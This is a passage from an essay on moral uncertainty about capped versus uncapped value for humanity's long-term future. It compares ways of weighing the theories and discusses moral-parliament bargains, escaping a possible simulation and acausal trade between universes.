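| Gap from worst to best | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Gap from worst to extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Pairwise comparison | 167 | 1,667 | 0.0003 |

The upside-focused option is better in every row except the first. Giving every theory the same gap between its worst and best values divides all the values of the theory with no lower cap by about 10,000, so the negative value it assigns to dystopia no longer outweighs the other theories' values.

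### Equal variance

Equal variance is meant to give each theory similar influence over choices in general. Using their own figures, Moorhouse and MacAskill find that it makes the two options look about equally attractive, with the safety-focused one slightly ahead.

That result depends on the probability distribution. Suppose extinction has a 10% chance and every future other than extinction, dystopia, and the best feasible future is a common-sense utopia. The table shows the gap from extinction to the best feasible future in standard deviations, which is the weight that gap gets.

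| Chance of best | Chance of dystopia | Gap, uncapped | Gap, capped above and below | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 3.1 | 3.3 | Upside-focused, narrowly |
| 10% | 0.1% | 3.3 | 3.9 | Safety-focused |
| 1% | 1% | 7.1 | 3.4 | Upside-focused |

Counterintuitively, making dystopia rarer helps the safety-focused option. On the theory with no lower cap, nearly all the variance comes from dystopia. If dystopia is rare, the standard deviation is small, so a 10% risk of dystopia is a large loss when measured in standard deviations. On that theory, the upside-focused option loses about one standard deviation in the first row and more than three in the second.

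Moorhouse and MacAskill say this method gives the gap between extinction and the best futures more weight on the uncapped theory than on either capped one. That also depends on the distribution. In this toy version, it is true only in the last row, where the best futures are rare and the uncapped theory puts almost everything near 0. They would probably expect something like the last row, since they think great futures are rare unless people aim at them. But someone more optimistic can't take the claim for granted.

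### Pairwise comparison

The pairwise method begins with suffering. The uncapped theory and the theory with only an upper cap both count bads in proportion to their amount, and they rank choices that involve only bads identically. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the two theories also agree about how bad suffering is. If the upper cap is very low, the capped theory is almost strict negative utilitarianism, and it seems plausible that negative and ordinary utilitarians disagree about happiness but not about suffering.

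If so, the worst feasible future is equally bad on both theories. The uncapped theory puts it at −1 and the other at −10,000, so one unit on the uncapped theory is worth 10,000 on the other. The two capped theories agree about every future better than extinction, so they can keep the same units. This gives the following scale:

| Future | Uncapped | Capped above and below | Capped above only |
|---|---|---|---|
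| Best feasible future | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −10,000 | −1 | −10,000 |

This scale is attractive because it makes the three theories nearly agree about the value of a happy society around one star. They still disagree about how much the rest of the universe could add, which is where one would expect a cap to make a difference.

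The weak point is the premise about suffering. A theory on which suffering matters a thousand times as much as happiness ranks every gamble the same way as one on which happiness matters a thousandth as much as suffering. So we can't tell from the rankings whether supporters of such a theory think suffering is worse than other people do, or think happiness is less good. Many of them would surely say that suffering is worse. If the theory with no lower cap treats suffering as more than about 5.5 times as bad as the uncapped theory does, the safety-focused option is better after all.

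MacAskill mentions draft work in which he estimates that, given moral uncertainty, bads should get roughly 4 to 10 times as much weight as goods. In the example's uncapped column alone, the better option depends on where in that range the weight falls. A weight of 4 gives the upside-focused option 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, against 0.05 for the safety-focused one. A weight of 10 gives the upside-focused option 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. The safety-focused option scores higher once the weight exceeds about 6.5.

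### Do fussy views deserve more weight?

Moorhouse and MacAskill stress that comparisons between theories are "very thorny", but they still conclude in favour of fussiness. On the methods of comparison they find most plausible, the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is greater if value is uncapped. So when every option is better than extinction, the uncapped theory should have the most influence, and the combined ranking will be fussy too.

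In the example, common-sense utopia falls below 0.5 on the combined scale if the uncapped theory has just over 1.2 times as much at stake as each capped theory. Even with equal stakes, it is no longer mostly great for anyone whose credence in the uncapped theory is above about 37.5%.

Their argument against equal stakes comes from the history of astronomy. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to learn that the universe people could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone who set the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future at 1 would have had to fit a billion times as much value into the same interval. The uncapped theory would then have kept only a billionth of its weight in a choice about a single planet. It seems absurd that discovering more galaxies should make a theory on which galaxies matter nearly irrelevant to decisions about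 Earth.

But a scale on which theories agree about small things has a corresponding problem, because even a tiny credence in uncapped value can decide the choice. In the worked examples, the best feasible future contains 10²⁴ times as much value as a common-sense utopia. Suppose a capped and an uncapped theory both give common-sense utopia a value of 1, and the cap is at 2. On the uncapped theory, a 0.001% chance of the best feasible future is worth 10¹⁹. On the capped theory, choosing that chance over a guaranteed common-sense utopia loses only about 1. Anyone with a credence above about 10⁻¹⁹ in uncapped value should therefore take the gamble.

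Nobody can sensibly be that confident that value is capped. So on this scale, people who adopt a capped view to avoid long shots will have to accept them anyway, because they can't rule out being wrong. Equal stakes avoid this result for choices between extinction and better futures, but they raise the astronomer's problem. The case for giving fussy views more weight is only as strong as one's willingness to act on very small credences, which is also what divides reckless theories from timid ones.

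### Should an uncapped view concede our universe?

Another argument is that uncapped views should have almost no influence here, however much is at stake. It treats the theories a person is unsure about as parties that could make deals with one another before anyone knew what the universe was like. Bostrom and Ord have suggested a similar model, a moral parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it.

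Suppose the reachable universe is equally likely to contain 10²² or 10⁴⁰ stars, and a linear view and a capped view are equally likely to decide how people use it. The linear delegate offers to give up all influence in the smaller universe if her chance of deciding in the larger one rises from 50% to 51%. She loses 2.5 × 10²¹ stars in expectation and gains 5 × 10³⁷. The capped delegate needs only a few stars in either case. His overall chance of getting what he wants rises from 50% to 74.5%, so he accepts.

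Then they find out that the universe is the smaller one. If the deal binds them, the capped view decides everything. Wei Dai argued in an earlier post, summarised in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), that since a total utilitarian ought to have traded influence in our universe for influence in much richer ones, it could be rational to act as if she had. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the same possibility in a footnote as a way to resist their own conclusion.

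In the two-option example, this would remove the problem of scale. Without the uncapped theory, the safety-focused option is better under both remaining theories, so it is the better choice at any exchange rate between them.

The obvious objection is that nobody made the deal. An insurer can keep the premium when a house doesn't burn down only because the owner bought the policy. The argument works only if people should keep agreements they would have made in ignorance, even after learning that they are on the losing side. Some decision theorists accept this "updateless" reasoning, but it is controversial, and *Beyond Astronomical Waste* grants that a total utilitarian may reject the argument.

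We also don't know that we are on the losing side. If there is still a one-in-a-million chance that people could reach 10⁴⁰ stars, the larger universe accounts for 10³⁴ stars in expectation and the smaller for 10²². A linear delegate who kept her influence in the larger universe would still have a strong interest in today's choices, because extinction now would forfeit that universe if it exists. All she has clearly given up is a say in how people use 10²² stars after learning that there are no more. The choice between the two options would probably come before then.

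The terms of the deal are also hard to set. Tarsney and Wilkinson explain in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* that the mere possibility of an infinite future makes the expected total value of every option infinite or undefined. A linear delegate who took infinite universes seriously might give up every finite universe, of any size, for the slightest extra influence in an infinite one, or she might be unable to rank any of the deals. The concession therefore looks more like another problem caused by unbounded value than a sensible bargain.

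Some capped views would also make such trades. Someone who caps the value of the whole universe has little to gain in a universe that is already full of other civilisations, so she would give up influence there for influence in emptier ones. Only someone who caps the difference humanity makes would care about all these universes roughly equally, and that is the cap that conflicts with stochastic dominance.

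### Influence over larger universes

*Beyond Astronomical Waste* then suggests what a total utilitarian could do instead of conceding. Our universe might be a simulation running inside a much richer one. The richer universe's inhabitants might let us out, or we might escape through a flaw in the simulation. Beings in richer universes might also work out what we would decide and act on it. A civilisation descended from ours could use some of its resources to look for such possibilities.

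If any of this is feasible, the stars within reach matter again on a linear view, as a means of affecting something larger. But a mistake anywhere in the reasoning could waste more than the whole visible universe, and we would never learn of it from experience. Wei Dai therefore prioritises making civilisation better at philosophy, including by building AI that can correct its users' philosophical errors. Dai answers the worry that this means chasing tiny chances of enormous value by saying that the post doesn't yet recommend doing so, only getting into a position to judge whether it makes sense.

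*Universes can specialize* (2026) draws a different conclusion from the idea of other universes. It considers acausal trade, in which parties who can never communicate cooperate by predicting what the others will do. If universes differ in what they produce efficiently, people with linear values could do better by making whatever their own universe is best suited to and relying on others to do the same. The stars we can reach might then be used mostly to make something that nobody here particularly values.

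One commenter couldn't see how he would benefit from goods that can never reach him. The reply was that he would benefit only if he cares about what happens in other universes, as a total utilitarian presumably does. Another objected that nothing we do can change what distant universes produce, so giving up our own preferred goods is a pure loss. The reply was that the situation resembles Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has already acted on a forecast of your choice. If people elsewhere cooperate only with those they predict will cooperate, and our policy is to refuse, they will have refused too.

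The post presents its conclusion as conditional on acausal cooperation working at all. That is a large assumption to make before handing over 10²² stars, and a linear utilitarian who doubts it has no reason yet to want the stars put to anything but their best use.
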